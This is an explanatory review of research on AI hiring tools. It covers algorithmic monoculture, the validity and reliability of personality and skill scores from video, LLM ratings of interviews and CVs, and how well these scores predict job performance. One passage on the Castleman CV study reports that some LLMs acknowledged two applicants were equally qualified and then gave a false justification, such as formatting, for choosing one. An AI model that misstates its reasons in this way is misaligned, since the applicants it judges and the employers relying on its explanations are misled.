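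- Estimated predictions and self-fulfilling prophecies. Managers treat probabilities as facts. A firm that gives extra training only to people with high scores will also find that they do better, and may credit the model.
- Path dependencies. A model built on the past tends to repeat it. Amazon based a recruiting tool on ten years of successful hires, who were mostly men, and abandoned it after it wrongly excluded women.
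- Less transparency and accountability. If nobody can reconstruct how the software reached a decision, it is hard to hold anyone responsible for it.
- Less autonomy for employees. One product draws up shop workers' schedules from sales data and movement sensors, which leaves their managers little to do except press a button.
- Marginalised human reasoning and weaker managerial competence. Managers who defer to software get less practice at judging people, and their employers value that skill less.

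Giermindl and colleagues expect all six to get worse as software takes over more of each decision. They support their list with arguments and illustrations, which don't show how often any of the six occurs. Much of the list also concerns existing employees. Self-fulfilling prophecies and path dependencies mainly give employers further reasons to distrust the scores, while the loss of accountability applies directly to applicants.

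The papers they reviewed also raise privacy concerns, which greater accuracy can worsen. Giermindl and colleagues warn that a firm could estimate how likely somebody is to become pregnant or mentally ill and use this in hiring. An applicant who chose not to mention her depression is harmed if software guesses at it from a recording, especially if the guess is right.

Interviewers may notice private things too, but applicants have a fair idea of what an interviewer can see and much less idea of what a balloon game reveals. An employer could tell a vendor to leave private information out, but that is difficult to do. Raghavan and colleagues point out that rich data such as video can carry information about health or ethnicity that even an expert may not realise the model is using.

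A related argument is about dignity. Giermindl and colleagues object that predictive software judges people by how likely they are to behave in some way, rather than by what they have done. They also draw on earlier work arguing that treating workers as data objects is a category error, because people are more than their measurable traits.

Nearly all selection involves generalising, which is a difficulty for this argument. An employer that requires a degree also judges applicants by what graduates are usually like. The argument seems stronger against a score based on games than against a work sample test, in which applicants do part of the job.

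Many people also feel that an employer owes rejected applicants a reason. Creel and Hellman, a philosopher and a legal scholar, think explanations are valuable because they can expose a forbidden reason such as race, tell people what to improve, and help them correct false information, such as a bankruptcy that never happened. None of these purposes requires people to be able to understand the employer's real rule. Creel and Hellman doubt that an employer wrongs the people he turns down if he announces that he will hire whomever he wants and no one, including him, can work out his method.

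This is a lower standard than full transparency, but a bare score doesn't meet it. An applicant who is told only that her gameplay scored below 0.5 can't tell whether the model used her race, what she should practise, or whether the game recorded her answers properly.

### One arbitrary employer and many

Creel and Hellman argue that rejecting applicants arbitrarily does not in itself wrong them. Suppose a hiring manager interviews only people who wear purple shoelaces. She applies her rule consistently, but it doesn't help her find good workers. The rejected applicants are in effect complaining that she failed to pursue her own interests efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no reason why she would owe them that. They make exceptions where an employer has promised to use particular criteria, or where the rule discriminates by race or sex.

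Creel and Hellman's conclusion changes when the same rule applies everywhere. Different managers have different quirks, so an applicant whom one manager rejects for an arbitrary reason can try another. If one piece of software replaces all of them, its quirks can shut the same people out of a whole line of work. Creel and Hellman think harm on this scale needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has none, because it doesn't even benefit the employers.

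Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, meaning that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Bommasani and colleagues report that over 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue, in May 2023.

Suppose an applicant is qualified for jobs at ten employers, and each employer's screening has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If the ten make their mistakes independently, the chance that all of them reject her is

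0.30¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006,

or about 6 in a million. If all ten use the same screener with the same settings, it makes the same decision ten times, and her chance of rejection everywhere is 30%. She can expect three wrongful rejections on average in either case. Each employer's error rate is also the same, so an employer that tested only its own tool would not notice the difference.

Different systems can also make the same mistakes. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) compared commercial systems for text, images and speech on eleven datasets. On one set of speech recordings, three companies' systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%.

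None of these data came from hiring, and human experts can also make the same mistakes as one another. In Toups and colleagues' study of skin-disease diagnosis, dermatologists' results were more uniform than the models'.

Shared training data or models may be part of the cause. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) found that models trained on the same data reliably failed more of the same people. Results were mixed for systems built on the same large pretrained model, and depended on how developers adapted it. So two employers that use the same LLM will not necessarily reject the same applicants.

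### Rejections from every job

The best evidence from hiring is the pymetrics study by Bommasani and colleagues. It covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, and pymetrics had no power to edit or veto the research. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were rejected for all four. Among those who applied for ten, 4% were rejected for all ten. If rejections were independent and each had a probability of 40% to 50%, the figure for ten would be 0.1% or less.

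Pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, so someone who played badly once could be judged on that result for most of a year.

Bommasani and colleagues also used 495 of the models to assess 939 people, including for jobs they had never applied for. Everyone passed at least 52. But people who applied only for jobs related to their earlier choices needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for every job below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

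These figures count all rejections, including justified ones. Some applicants are weaker than others, so even excellent employers working separately would often reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether the games predict performance, so nobody knows how many of the 4% would have been good at the work.

They compare pymetrics with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. Rejections in that experiment were distributed almost exactly as they would be if each firm had decided independently. But the researchers had designed the CVs to be equally appealing, which weakens the comparison, because differences in quality between applicants are an important reason for employers to agree.

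### Does monoculture leave anyone worse off?

Manish Raghavan, who led the 2019 vendor review, also defends monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that sharing an algorithm does not change how many people end up without work. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one whatever software the firms use. With a shared ranking, the first firm hires the top candidate and the next hires the runner-up. An applicant rejected by one firm can therefore still be hired by another, once stronger candidates have taken jobs elsewhere.

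Separate algorithms can also exclude people. Someone ranked second by every algorithm may get no job offer if each firm has a different first choice. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm may be easier to check for discrimination, and that any decent one would update its assessment of people who gain new credentials or experience. They conclude that exclusion gives no clear reason to prefer many algorithms to one.

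This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture causes unemployment, provided firms fill the same number of jobs either way. They might not if they all compete for the same candidates, or if they would rather leave a post empty than hire someone below a fixed score.

That answer is less satisfying to the qualified applicant in the example above. She complains that one mistake lost her ten jobs, and it doesn't help her that ten other people got them. Hedden and Raghavan would say that somebody has to miss out, but Creel and Hellman would say that the employers still need a reason for it to be her. The pymetrics data also suggest that real tools can be slow to respond when people change.

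Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that monoculture can make hiring less accurate. The main model comes from *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan. In it, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each can use its own algorithm or a more accurate one that is available to both. For some levels of accuracy, each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other firm does, but the average quality of the two hires would be higher if both used their own.

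When firms share an algorithm, decision quality can fall across the market even though every firm has chosen sensibly, because two independent algorithms contain more information than one. A second firm with its own algorithm reassesses the remaining applicants, while one using the shared algorithm takes the next name on the same list, including any mistakes in the ranking.

The loss may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the total loss in a related model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves open how large the loss could be in other models of monoculture. Even a small total loss could fall heavily on a few people.

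Hedden and Raghavan suggest keeping the extra information by combining many algorithms into one, for instance by averaging their scores, but they are unsure whether this is practical. Creel and Hellman would like governments to stop any one company's algorithms from dominating a sector, but they expect that rival products trained on similar data might still reject the same people. They also propose adding some randomness to the algorithms, so that an error at one employer doesn't repeat at all the others. Each employer would then have to pass over some applicants whom its model rates highly, mostly for the benefit of people it will never employ, but it would learn how some low scorers perform.

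## Whether the scores measure personality and skill

Hiring tools often label their scores with the names of traits and skills, such as conscientiousness or conflict resolution. An employer that has studied a job and decided it needs conscientious people can use a conscientiousness score only if the score has construct validity, meaning that it measures conscientiousness.

Psychologists check in several ways whether a score measures the quality it is named after. If the balloon game measures risk-taking, people who score high on it should also come out as risk-takers on other measures. Scores on the game should be less closely related to other qualities, such as fast reactions. Someone who plays again two weeks later should get a similar score. A game could easily pass one of these checks and fail another.

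Personality scores are especially hard to check because nobody can observe a trait directly. Researchers have to compare the software's scores with either people's answers to questionnaires about themselves or ratings by somebody else, and these two measures often disagree.

### Personality from recorded interviews

In *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (2021), Hickman, Bosch and colleagues built their own scoring software with public research funding and tested it on 1,073 people in mock interviews. There was one group of online workers and two groups of students, and each group answered different questions. Another 99 students did the same interview twice, about two weeks apart on average.

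The software turned each recording into verbal, vocal and facial features. It counted the transcript's words, long words, common phrases and words in categories such as anxiety. The vocal features included pitch, loudness and speaking rate. The facial features were head position and the strength of 19 small movements, such as the mouth movement in a smile. Hickman and colleagues avoided ready-made emotion labels because expressions depend heavily on the situation, and an applicant, for example, may be working hard to look calm.

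Researchers trained one set of models on people's questionnaire answers about themselves and another on ratings by observers, mostly students with an hour or two of training, who watched recordings of those people. They then tested each model on groups it had not been trained on. Scores from the models trained on observers' ratings correlated .37 on average with observers' ratings of the new people. Scores from the models trained on self-ratings correlated only .07 with the new people's self-ratings.

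One likely reason is that the observers and the software worked from the same few minutes of video. Someone filling in a questionnaire can draw on years of private thoughts and past behaviour, most of which never comes up in an interview.

The results also varied a lot between traits. The table covers the models trained on observers, and every figure is a correlation.

| Trait | Observers' ratings and self-ratings | Software and observers | Same model, two interviews | Different models, two interviews |
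|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .33 | .65 | .70 | .66 |
| Conscientiousness | .09 | .42 | .65 | .53 |
| Openness | .15 | .35 | .52 | .31 |
| Agreeableness | .30 | .34 | .43 | .19 |
| Emotional stability | .20 | .27 | .23 | .05 |

The models measure extraversion well throughout, which makes sense because talkative, lively people are easy to spot on video. They measure emotional stability poorly. The last column compares a person's score from one model at one interview with their score from a second model, trained on a different group, at the other interview. For emotional stability that correlation is .05, so two vendors could follow the same procedure and produce practically unrelated scores.

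Even the better figures for repeat interviews are low compared with those for questionnaires. Hickman and colleagues cite a study in which questionnaire scores for the Big Five correlated between .63 and .83 over six years. Interview scores given by people are not very stable either. In another study they cite, ratings from interviews a year apart correlated between .26 and .35.

The first column matters most for what an employer can conclude. Observers' ratings of conscientiousness were almost unrelated to people's ratings of themselves. Software that copied the observers perfectly would therefore measure the impression a person makes on video, and would be almost useless for predicting people's own answers.

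An impression can still be informative. People flatter themselves in questionnaires, and *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, by Sylvara, Wang and colleagues, cites research in which other people's ratings predicted outcomes better than self-ratings. But a few minutes of video gives observers little to judge from, and Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that their observers may have shared stereotypes about appearance, which the software would copy.

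### What a conscientiousness score responds to

Hickman and colleagues also looked at which features the models used. People got higher extraversion scores if they talked more, louder and faster, and if their smiles varied more. References to helping people raised agreeableness scores. For conscientiousness, all three models gave higher scores for longer answers and longer words, and lower scores for words of assent such as "OK" and "yes".

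Hickman and colleagues consider these features relevant to the traits. That seems fair for extraversion, but long words could just as well reflect a large vocabulary. The students' self-reported grades and test results give some reason to suspect this. Conscientious people tend to get better grades, while scores on the verbal part of the SAT, a US college entrance test, are more closely related to openness.

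In one student group, conscientiousness scores from the two models trained on other groups both correlated .19 with verbal SAT scores, but −.05 and .05 with college grades. The students' ratings of their own conscientiousness showed the opposite pattern, correlating .06 with the SAT and .20 with grades. The pattern was less clear in the other student group, where the software's scores correlated .11 and .21 with high-school grades. Hickman and colleagues treat the links with academic results as initial support for the software.

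 The pattern in the first group suggests, tentatively since it is only one group, that the software was partly scoring vocabulary.

The scores separated the traits somewhat. On average, they correlated .37 with observers' ratings of the same trait and about .20 with ratings of the other four. In a 2005 study of personality interviews conducted by people, the equivalent figures were .32 and .20, so the software was no worse than human interviewers at separating the traits.

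### Language models and chatbots

An LLM can rate personality from a transcript without being given any examples. Zhang, Koutsoumpis and colleagues tried this with two old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in *Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews?* They recruited 685 people to apply for an invented management traineeship and record answers to eight questions, four about extraversion and four about conscientiousness.

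The results are given as R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving everyone the average score. The figures below compare each model with trained observers.

| Model | Extraversion | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .40 | .08 |
| GPT-4 | .53 | .11 |
| Smaller model trained on these interviews | .36 | .23 |

GPT-4's results imply that its ratings of extraversion correlated at least .73 with the observers' ratings, which is impressive for a model that had only the words. For conscientiousness, the correlation could be as low as .33. Agreement with self-ratings was again much lower, at .18 for extraversion and below zero for conscientiousness.

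The weak conscientiousness result was partly due to the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4 which aspect of the trait each question was about, such as diligence or organisation, and averaged its ratings of those aspects, R² rose from .11 to about .41, well above the trained model's. An employer that writes a quick prompt could get much worse measurements than the same LLM can produce.

Chatbots can ask questions and collect the answers for scoring. Sylvara and colleagues describe earlier work, including a 2023 study by Fan and colleagues, that trained models on self-ratings to infer personality from chatbot conversations. The resulting scores agreed reasonably well with self-ratings but separated the traits less clearly. In the Fan study, adding these scores to a college entrance test and self-ratings also improved predictions of academic performance. Sylvara and colleagues say that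 earlier chatbots asked for life stories, which are unsuitable for hiring because they can cover childhood memories, religion and politics.

In one study, the researchers' own chatbot asked 130 students and 88 working adults about behaviour at work. They typed much shorter answers than interviewees had given to human interviewers, which left less to score. The LLM's scores agreed moderately with human ratings, but scores for different traits overlapped so much that the interview format seemed to affect them more than the traits did.

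Machine scores and self-ratings together predicted helpful behaviour at work better than self-ratings alone. But participants reported that behaviour themselves, so this is not evidence that colleagues or managers would have noticed it.

### Faces and online traces

Some software scores personality from a photograph alone. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) used AI to extract Big Five scores from pictures of 96,000 MBA graduates and compared the scores with the graduates' LinkedIn career data. These "Photo Big 5" scores predicted business school rank, pay and career advancement. They were about as predictive as race, attractiveness or educational background, and only weakly related to test scores.

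A link between the software's scores and pay does not show that the scores measure personality. Employers can see faces too, and they may pay more to people who look confident or well-off, whatever their personality. Software that measured only signs of wealth, such as an expensive haircut, might therefore also predict pay. If the link comes from employers' prejudices, a firm that screens applicants by photograph will repeat those prejudices.

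Graduates also tended to work in occupations that value the traits in their photo scores, and they earned more when their scores matched their occupation. This finding is harder to dismiss, because a general preference for good-looking people would raise their pay in every occupation, not just the matching ones. Stereotypes could still explain it if sales managers favour people who look outgoing and banks favour people who look careful. Comparing the photo scores with ratings by people who know the graduates well would test more directly whether the scores measure personality.

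Guenzel and colleagues warn that the growing use of such scores in screening raises concerns about individual autonomy and statistical discrimination, which means judging people by the average of a group they resemble. Statistical discrimination is a concern even if the scores are partly right, because an organised person whose face resembles those of disorganised people would get a low score and could do little about it.

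In video interviews, the face seems to matter less than the words. Facial features and head position accounted for 28% of the weight in Hickman and colleagues' extraversion models and 9% in their conscientiousness models. For the other three traits, words alone accounted for at least 80%. Hickman and colleagues note that some vendors played down the role of non-verbal behaviour after critics raised concerns about discrimination, but had made conflicting statements at other times.

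Social media posts give software more text to work with. Hickman and colleagues cite a 2015 study that trained models on the Facebook posts and self-ratings of nearly 70,000 people. The models' scores correlated .38 with the self-ratings, compared with .07 for interviews. This suggests that Hickman and colleagues' self-rating models may have failed partly for lack of data, since they were trained on between 170 and 382 people.

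A model that works on one kind of text may not work on another. In earlier research by Hickman and colleagues, a personality model developed on Twitter posts did not seem to work on transcripts of mock interviews. An employer should therefore be wary of a vendor that has tested its software on social media posts and sells it for interviews.

### Rating skills in interview answers

Skills should be easier to score than personality, because a rubric can describe what a good answer contains. Recent LLMs apply rubrics much as people do. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) compared an LLM's ratings of conflict resolution and project management in conversations with those of human experts. The experts agreed moderately with each other, at .45 to .64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The LLM agreed with the experts about as closely as they agreed with each other.

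Rubin and Grissom (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, gave six LLMs a task close to scoring a real structured interview. Teachers and other staff who hoped to become school principals in Tennessee explained how they would hire teachers, in 188 written answers and 124 spoken ones. GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 often agreed with the average human score more closely than the human scorers agreed with one another.

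An average is easier to match than one person's score, so this comparison doesn't show that the LLMs were better than people. If any two human scorers correlate .60, another equally good scorer would correlate about .70 with the average of three of them. An LLM that correlated .65 with that average would beat the .60 but still do worse than the additional human scorer.

LLMs and human scorers agreed more on concrete points, such as which candidate someone preferred, than on the quality of that person's reasoning. Adding sample answers to the prompt helped the weaker models most and made little difference to the best ones. Rubin and Grissom say they tested whether LLMs could replace human scorers, not whether the human scores were valid.

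Professional recruiters' judgments were harder to reproduce in Zhang and colleagues' study. Two recruiters rated each applicant's competences and overall interview performance, and both GPT models had an R² below zero in predicting these ratings. However, R² also falls when a model scores everyone too high, even if it ranks them in the same order as the recruiters. If recruiters give three applicants 1, 2 and 3 and an LLM gives them 3, 4 and 5, the LLM's ranking is perfect but its R² is −5.

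Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared who would be selected. When they selected fewer than ten of the 685 applicants, less than 10% of the LLMs' choices matched the recruiters'. The overlap exceeded 50% only when they selected more than 200, and random selection of that many would produce an overlap of about 29%. The LLMs had given many applicants similar high scores, so they were poor at picking out the best.

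However, the recruiters' ratings were an inconsistent standard. The average of two recruiters' ratings had a reliability of only .56, which implies that one recruiter's ratings correlated about .39 with another's. A different pair of recruiters would also have chosen a somewhat different top ten.

Even a good rubric can lead to a wrong conclusion if an answer is incomplete. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, distinguishes an answer that describes bad practice from one that leaves something out. An applicant who does not mention testing her code may test it every day. A live interviewer could ask her, but software that scores a recording has to give a low mark, guess or decline to decide.

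### Whether the same answer gets the same score

Unlike a conventional scoring model, an LLM may score the same answer differently each time. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each transcript twice, using a setting that allows a fair amount of randomness. The two ratings correlated .79 for extraversion and .61 for conscientiousness.

Averaging several runs is an easy remedy for this. Five runs would raise the reliability of the conscientiousness rating from .61 to .89, according to the formula for combining raters. Rubin and Grissom found that about ten runs were enough for a stable average in their data.

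Running the model more times cannot help when applicants give different answers on different days. Zhang and colleagues invited 145 people back after 7 to 24 months. GPT-4's ratings from the two occasions correlated at .59 for extraversion and .39 for conscientiousness, below the .80 that the researchers cite as the recommended minimum for hiring. Its ratings of overall interview performance were much more consistent, at .85, although they matched the recruiters' ratings poorly.

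Studies of newer models seem to contradict each other on reliability. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) tested nine models, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini, on ten interview answers and found reliabilities from .16 to .85. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) had 34 models rate descriptions of people repeatedly and found an average reliability of .965.

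Much of this difference could come from the material. Reliability depends on how much the answers differ as well as on how much the ratings wobble:

reliability = s² / (s² + e²),

where s is the spread of the answers' true scores and e is the typical random error. In the interview study, the least consistent models had a random error of about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. If the true scores have a spread of 0.3 points, reliability is .36. If they have a spread of 1.2 points, the same error gives a reliability of .90.

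The ten interview answers came from a popular collection of model answers, so they were probably all fairly good. This could also explain why the models rated 77% of them "Leaning Hire" and never used "No Hire". The social-attraction study deliberately included attractive, mixed and unattractive profiles, which are easy to tell apart. A whole pool of applicants may be more like those profiles, but the applicants close to the cut-off are more like the interview answers, and small errors are most likely to change their results.

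Replacing one model with another can also change the ranking. In the interview study, the rankings by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-pro correlated only .25, while correlations between some models from different companies reached .87. These figures are rough because they rest on only ten answers, but they give employers good reason to repeat their checks whenever a vendor updates the model.

The wording of an answer may also affect the software's recommendation. Alsayed generated interview answers in three styles that were meant to contain the same evidence, then withheld a recommendation unless the software reached the same one for all three. In a final test with 216 answers, this rule withheld 11 recommendations that would otherwise have gone ahead. Ten of the 11 agreed with the reference judgments, so the rule mostly blocked apparently correct recommendations. AI helped make those judgments, and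 no real applicants took part.

### Skills on a CV

The CV test by Castleman and colleagues needs no human ratings, because the researchers know which CV in each pair is better. AI wrote the CVs to fit 186 real job advertisements, and the two CVs in a pair differed by one, two or three qualifications. The models could choose either CV or decline to choose.

The table shows how often each model chose the stronger CV. The last column is for software-engineering CVs based on real ones that people posted on Reddit.

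| Model | CVs differ by one qualification | CVs differ by three | Based on real CVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 99% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 98% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79% | 97% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 98% | 81% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 70% | 93% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 77% | 66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 92% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 82% | 43% |

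All nine models date from 2024 or 2025 and are now old. Larger and newer models generally did better, so current ones would probably improve on these results. An employer may still be using an older or smaller model because it is cheaper, and the table shows how much the choice of model can matter.

The first column is the most relevant to competitive jobs, where many applicants have nearly the same qualifications. For eight of the nine models, at least 84% of the errors in that column were refusals to choose. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, chose the weaker CV in about two-thirds of its errors. Refusals are less serious than they look because an employer could pass those cases to a person, but many real systems force the model to choose.

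Castleman and colleagues also tested pairs with equal qualifications but different wording and demographic cues, such as names. The right response was to decline to choose, which Gemini 2.5 Pro did 99% of the time for software-engineering jobs and Llama 3.1 8B only 18%. Some models acknowledged that the two applicants were equally qualified, then justified choosing one with a false reason, such as better formatting when the formatting was similar. An LLM's written explanation is therefore poor evidence of why it preferred an applicant.

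The models were slightly less accurate when the CVs differed in soft skills, such as curiosity, than when they differed in educational credentials (81% against 85%). CVs are also least informative about soft skills, because anyone can write that they are curious. Even a model that always chose the stronger CV would only be comparing applicants' claims about themselves, so it would rank an applicant who invented a qualification above an otherwise identical applicant who did not.

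## Whether the scores predict performance at work

A "conscientiousness" score that really reflects vocabulary can still be useful to an employer if high scorers do the job well. To find out whether they do, researchers have to follow people into work and measure their performance there. Few studies of machine scoring have done this. Predicting who passes the next interview, or who later lists a new job on LinkedIn, doesn't show how well those people do the job.

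### Competency scores from video interviews

The most detailed evidence on a commercial product comes from *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, 2024). Four of the five authors worked for HireVue, which developed the software they tested. The software scores 15 competencies, such as adaptability and problem solving, using only the words in an applicant's recorded answers, not facial expressions or tone of voice.

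HireVue hired 30 people and trained them for several hours to rate real applicants' answers on a scale from "novice" to "expert". At least two people rated each answer, and the software was trained on these ratings. On answers held out from training, the software's scores correlated .66 on average with the human ratings. This is a good result because the averaged human ratings had a reliability of .66, so even a perfect measure of what the raters agreed on would have reached only about .81. Applicants who did a second interview, about six weeks later on average, got fairly similar scores (a correlation of .72).

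The software was less good at telling the competencies apart. Its scores for different competencies correlated .58 on average. Its communication scores correlated .74 with its scores for other competencies, but only .66 with human ratings of communication. Liff and colleagues point out that people who communicate badly also give less evidence of their other skills.

This overlap limits what an employer gains by measuring several competencies. Suppose five scores each have a validity of .20. If they were unrelated, their total would have a validity of about .45. If they correlate .58 with one another, the validity of the total is only about .25.

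To test whether the scores predict performance, Liff and colleagues used data on 1,124 workers at five US organisations.

| Job | Workers | Competencies scored | Measure of performance | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance sales by phone | 228 | 1 | Revenue relative to marketing cost | .27 |
| Retail call centre | 165 | 5 | Supervisors' evaluations, adherence to standards and customer ratings | .23 |
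| Insurance call centre | 259 | 5 | Customer satisfaction | .26 |
| Factory maintenance | 292 | 1 | Supervisor's rating after 90 days | .20 |
| Insurance call centre | 180 | 2 | Supervisor's rating after 90 days | .23 |

The average, weighted by sample size, is .24. The results are consistent across quite different measures of performance, including sales and customer ratings, which don't depend on a supervisor's opinion. In four of the five organisations, workers did the interview as applicants, and the employer measured their performance later.

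However, four of the five samples come from call centres, where speaking clearly is a large part of the job. A score that mostly reflects communication could predict performance well there and much less well for accountants or engineers. The sample of maintenance workers is some evidence against this worry, but the scores had the lowest validity in that sample. Liff and colleagues also did not register their analysis in advance, so readers can't tell whether data from other HireVue clients gave weaker results.

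### Why .24 is not directly comparable with .42

The software's correlation of .24 compares with .32 for structured interviews scored by people, with neither figure corrected. Sackett and colleagues' revised estimate of .42 for structured interviews includes a correction for unreliable performance ratings, so it isn't directly comparable with the software's .24.

Correcting the software's validity of .24 for performance ratings with a reliability of .60 gives about .31. This is a rough figure, because that reliability describes supervisors' ratings, and three of the five samples used something else. Whether or not both figures are corrected, the software has about three-quarters of the validity of an average structured interview scored by people. It still seems clearly better than an unstructured interview, which has a corrected validity of .19.

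The true figure for the software could be higher, because range restriction may have lowered the correlations. Liff and colleagues could not correct for it because they did not know enough about how each organisation had used the scores.

It is unclear why the software did worse, because nobody rated the same 1,124 interviews by hand. The cause could be the scoring, the lack of a live interviewer to ask follow-up questions, or the jobs involved. The software's average is also based on only five estimates, compared with 105 for human-scored interviews.

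### Written and spoken answers

*Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection* (Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues, 2023) combines six separate projects and includes three studies of machine-scored answers. Its authors include staff of Modern Hire and DDI, which sell assessments, and of Amazon. In all three studies, developers trained a model to reproduce human ratings of the answers, then compared its scores with supervisors' ratings of the same people at work.

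| Answers | People | Validity of human scores | Validity of machine scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers' emails, scored for coaching | 156 | .16 | .26 |
| Managers' emails, scored for influence | 156 | .19 | .23 |
| Management applicants' short written answers | 260 | not measured | .07 |
| Technology workers' spoken answers | 290 | .13 | .12 |

None of these figures includes corrections. The machine scores for the emails are averages of three models.

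The emails came from an exercise that simulates a manager's work, such as coaching an irritated employee who is always late. The models had learned from human assessors, but predicted supervisors' ratings better than the assessors did. This fits the older finding that a model of a judge usually predicts better than the judge. The study had only 156 managers, so the difference could be due to chance. But adding the best model's scores to the assessors' scores improved predictions by a statistically significant amount.

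It is less clear what the email models' scores measured. The best model's scores had an average correlation of .74 with answer length, compared with .50 for the assessors' scores. A longer email may cover more of what the situation requires, but applicants could also learn to pad their answers.

The second study shows that software can match human ratings closely and still predict job performance poorly. Applicants for management jobs answered questions about problems such as competition between colleagues, and the software scored several competencies. The employer used two of them, collaboration and developing internal talent. The software's scores for each correlated .77 with human ratings, but their combined score correlated only .07 with supervisors' later ratings, which was not statistically significant. Even .07 may be an overestimate, because the employer had chosen the two competencies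 partly for their links with job performance.

Koenig and colleagues could not tell whether the problem lay in the model or in the human ratings used to train it. The employer kept the questions, which counted for about 10% of an applicant's total score. The share of managers whom supervisors rated above average was 3.5 to 12.1 percentage points higher in the top half of scores than in the bottom half, depending on the measure of performance. Koenig and colleagues advise using such scores only to supplement a well-tested assessment.

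In the third study, interns and recent graduates at a large technology company recorded spoken answers to workplace scenarios. At least five psychologists rated each person. The psychologists disagreed a lot (their individual scores correlated below .30), but their average score was very reliable. The software's scores correlated closely with this average (.76) and predicted performance about as well as the average did.

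The model could therefore replace a large panel of raters, but the panel's ratings had a validity of only .13.

Koenig and colleagues correct the software's validity from .12 to .23. Adjusting for unreliable performance ratings raises it to about .17. The rest of the increase comes from a correction for range restriction, which they apply because these workers had already passed a demanding selection process. This correction is reasonable in principle, but nearly half of the final figure comes from statistical adjustment. The participants were also volunteers who already had their jobs, and applicants might answer differently.

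### Work history

CVs and application forms contain a lot of information that simple counts leave out. An applicant's years of experience predict performance poorly, but the kind of experience may predict it better.

Sajjadiani, Sojourner and colleagues (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Translate Applicant Work History Into Predictors of Performance*, tested whether such scores predict performance, using about 16,000 applicants for teaching jobs in Minneapolis public schools. Their software measured how relevant each applicant's past jobs were to teaching. It also used applicants' stated reasons for leaving earlier jobs to separate those escaping a bad job from those moving to a better one.

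Sajjadiani and colleagues compared these measures with later outcomes for the people the district hired, including students' evaluations, experts' observations of lessons and gains in students' test scores. Hires with more relevant experience or a history of moving to better jobs tended to do better, while those with a history of escaping bad jobs tended to do worse. Using several outcomes is a strength because no single supervisor's prejudice could affect them all. The researchers were testing their own method, not a vendor's product, and the study was partly funded by the US Department of Education and a university grant.

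An employer could understand and question these measures, unlike a score based on thousands of separate words. This doesn't make them fair to every applicant. For example, someone who truthfully said she left a job because of an abusive manager would be recorded as having a history of escaping a bad job.

In *Using Natural Language Processing to Increase Prediction and Reduce Subgroup Differences*, Campion, Campion and colleagues (2024) studied 1,828 applicants for US Air Force officer training. Boards of three senior officers normally score each application using ability tests, numerical facts such as college grades, and written sections about past duties, achievements and goals. The researchers used software to score the written sections.

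The software's scores predicted performance in training, even after the researchers allowed for test results, numerical facts and the Board's own score. The Boards had access to the same text, so they may have overlooked useful information or weighed it inconsistently. But performance data exist only for people the Boards chose, and this range restriction makes the Boards look less accurate and makes it easier for another score to improve the prediction.

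Performance in training also differs from performance as an officer, since someone can do well on a course and later struggle to lead a unit. According to Purdue University, the Air Force commissioned the study and employed six of its eight authors.

### Training a model on job results

Most of the models above learned from human ratings of applicants. In *Behavioral Measures Improve AI Hiring*, Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2025) instead trained a model to predict a job result, whether a loan officer would earn a bonus in the first year. The loan officers worked in microfinance, which provides small loans to people whom ordinary banks often don't serve. The model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

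*Improving AI Hiring*, a summary of the study on a research blog, reports that a model using only demographic information was right 65.1% of the time about people outside its training data. When the researchers added survey answers about attitudes and behaviour, accuracy rose to 69.7%. The most useful answers concerned people's willingness to take risks, their patience, and their confidence in their answers to a cognitive test.

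These accuracy figures are hard to interpret without knowing how common bonuses were. If 60% of loan officers earn one, a model that predicts a bonus for everyone is right 60% of the time. The improvement is still useful, because employers can collect survey answers cheaply and many would rather not base hiring decisions on demographic information.

Applicants have more reason to flatter themselves than current employees answering a research survey, so a model that works on current employees might fail in hiring. Dargnies and colleagues tested this further by predicting the later performance of new employees and by running a hiring experiment. Applicants in the experiment seemed to adjust some answers, for instance by reporting lower neuroticism, but the model still predicted who would earn a bonus.

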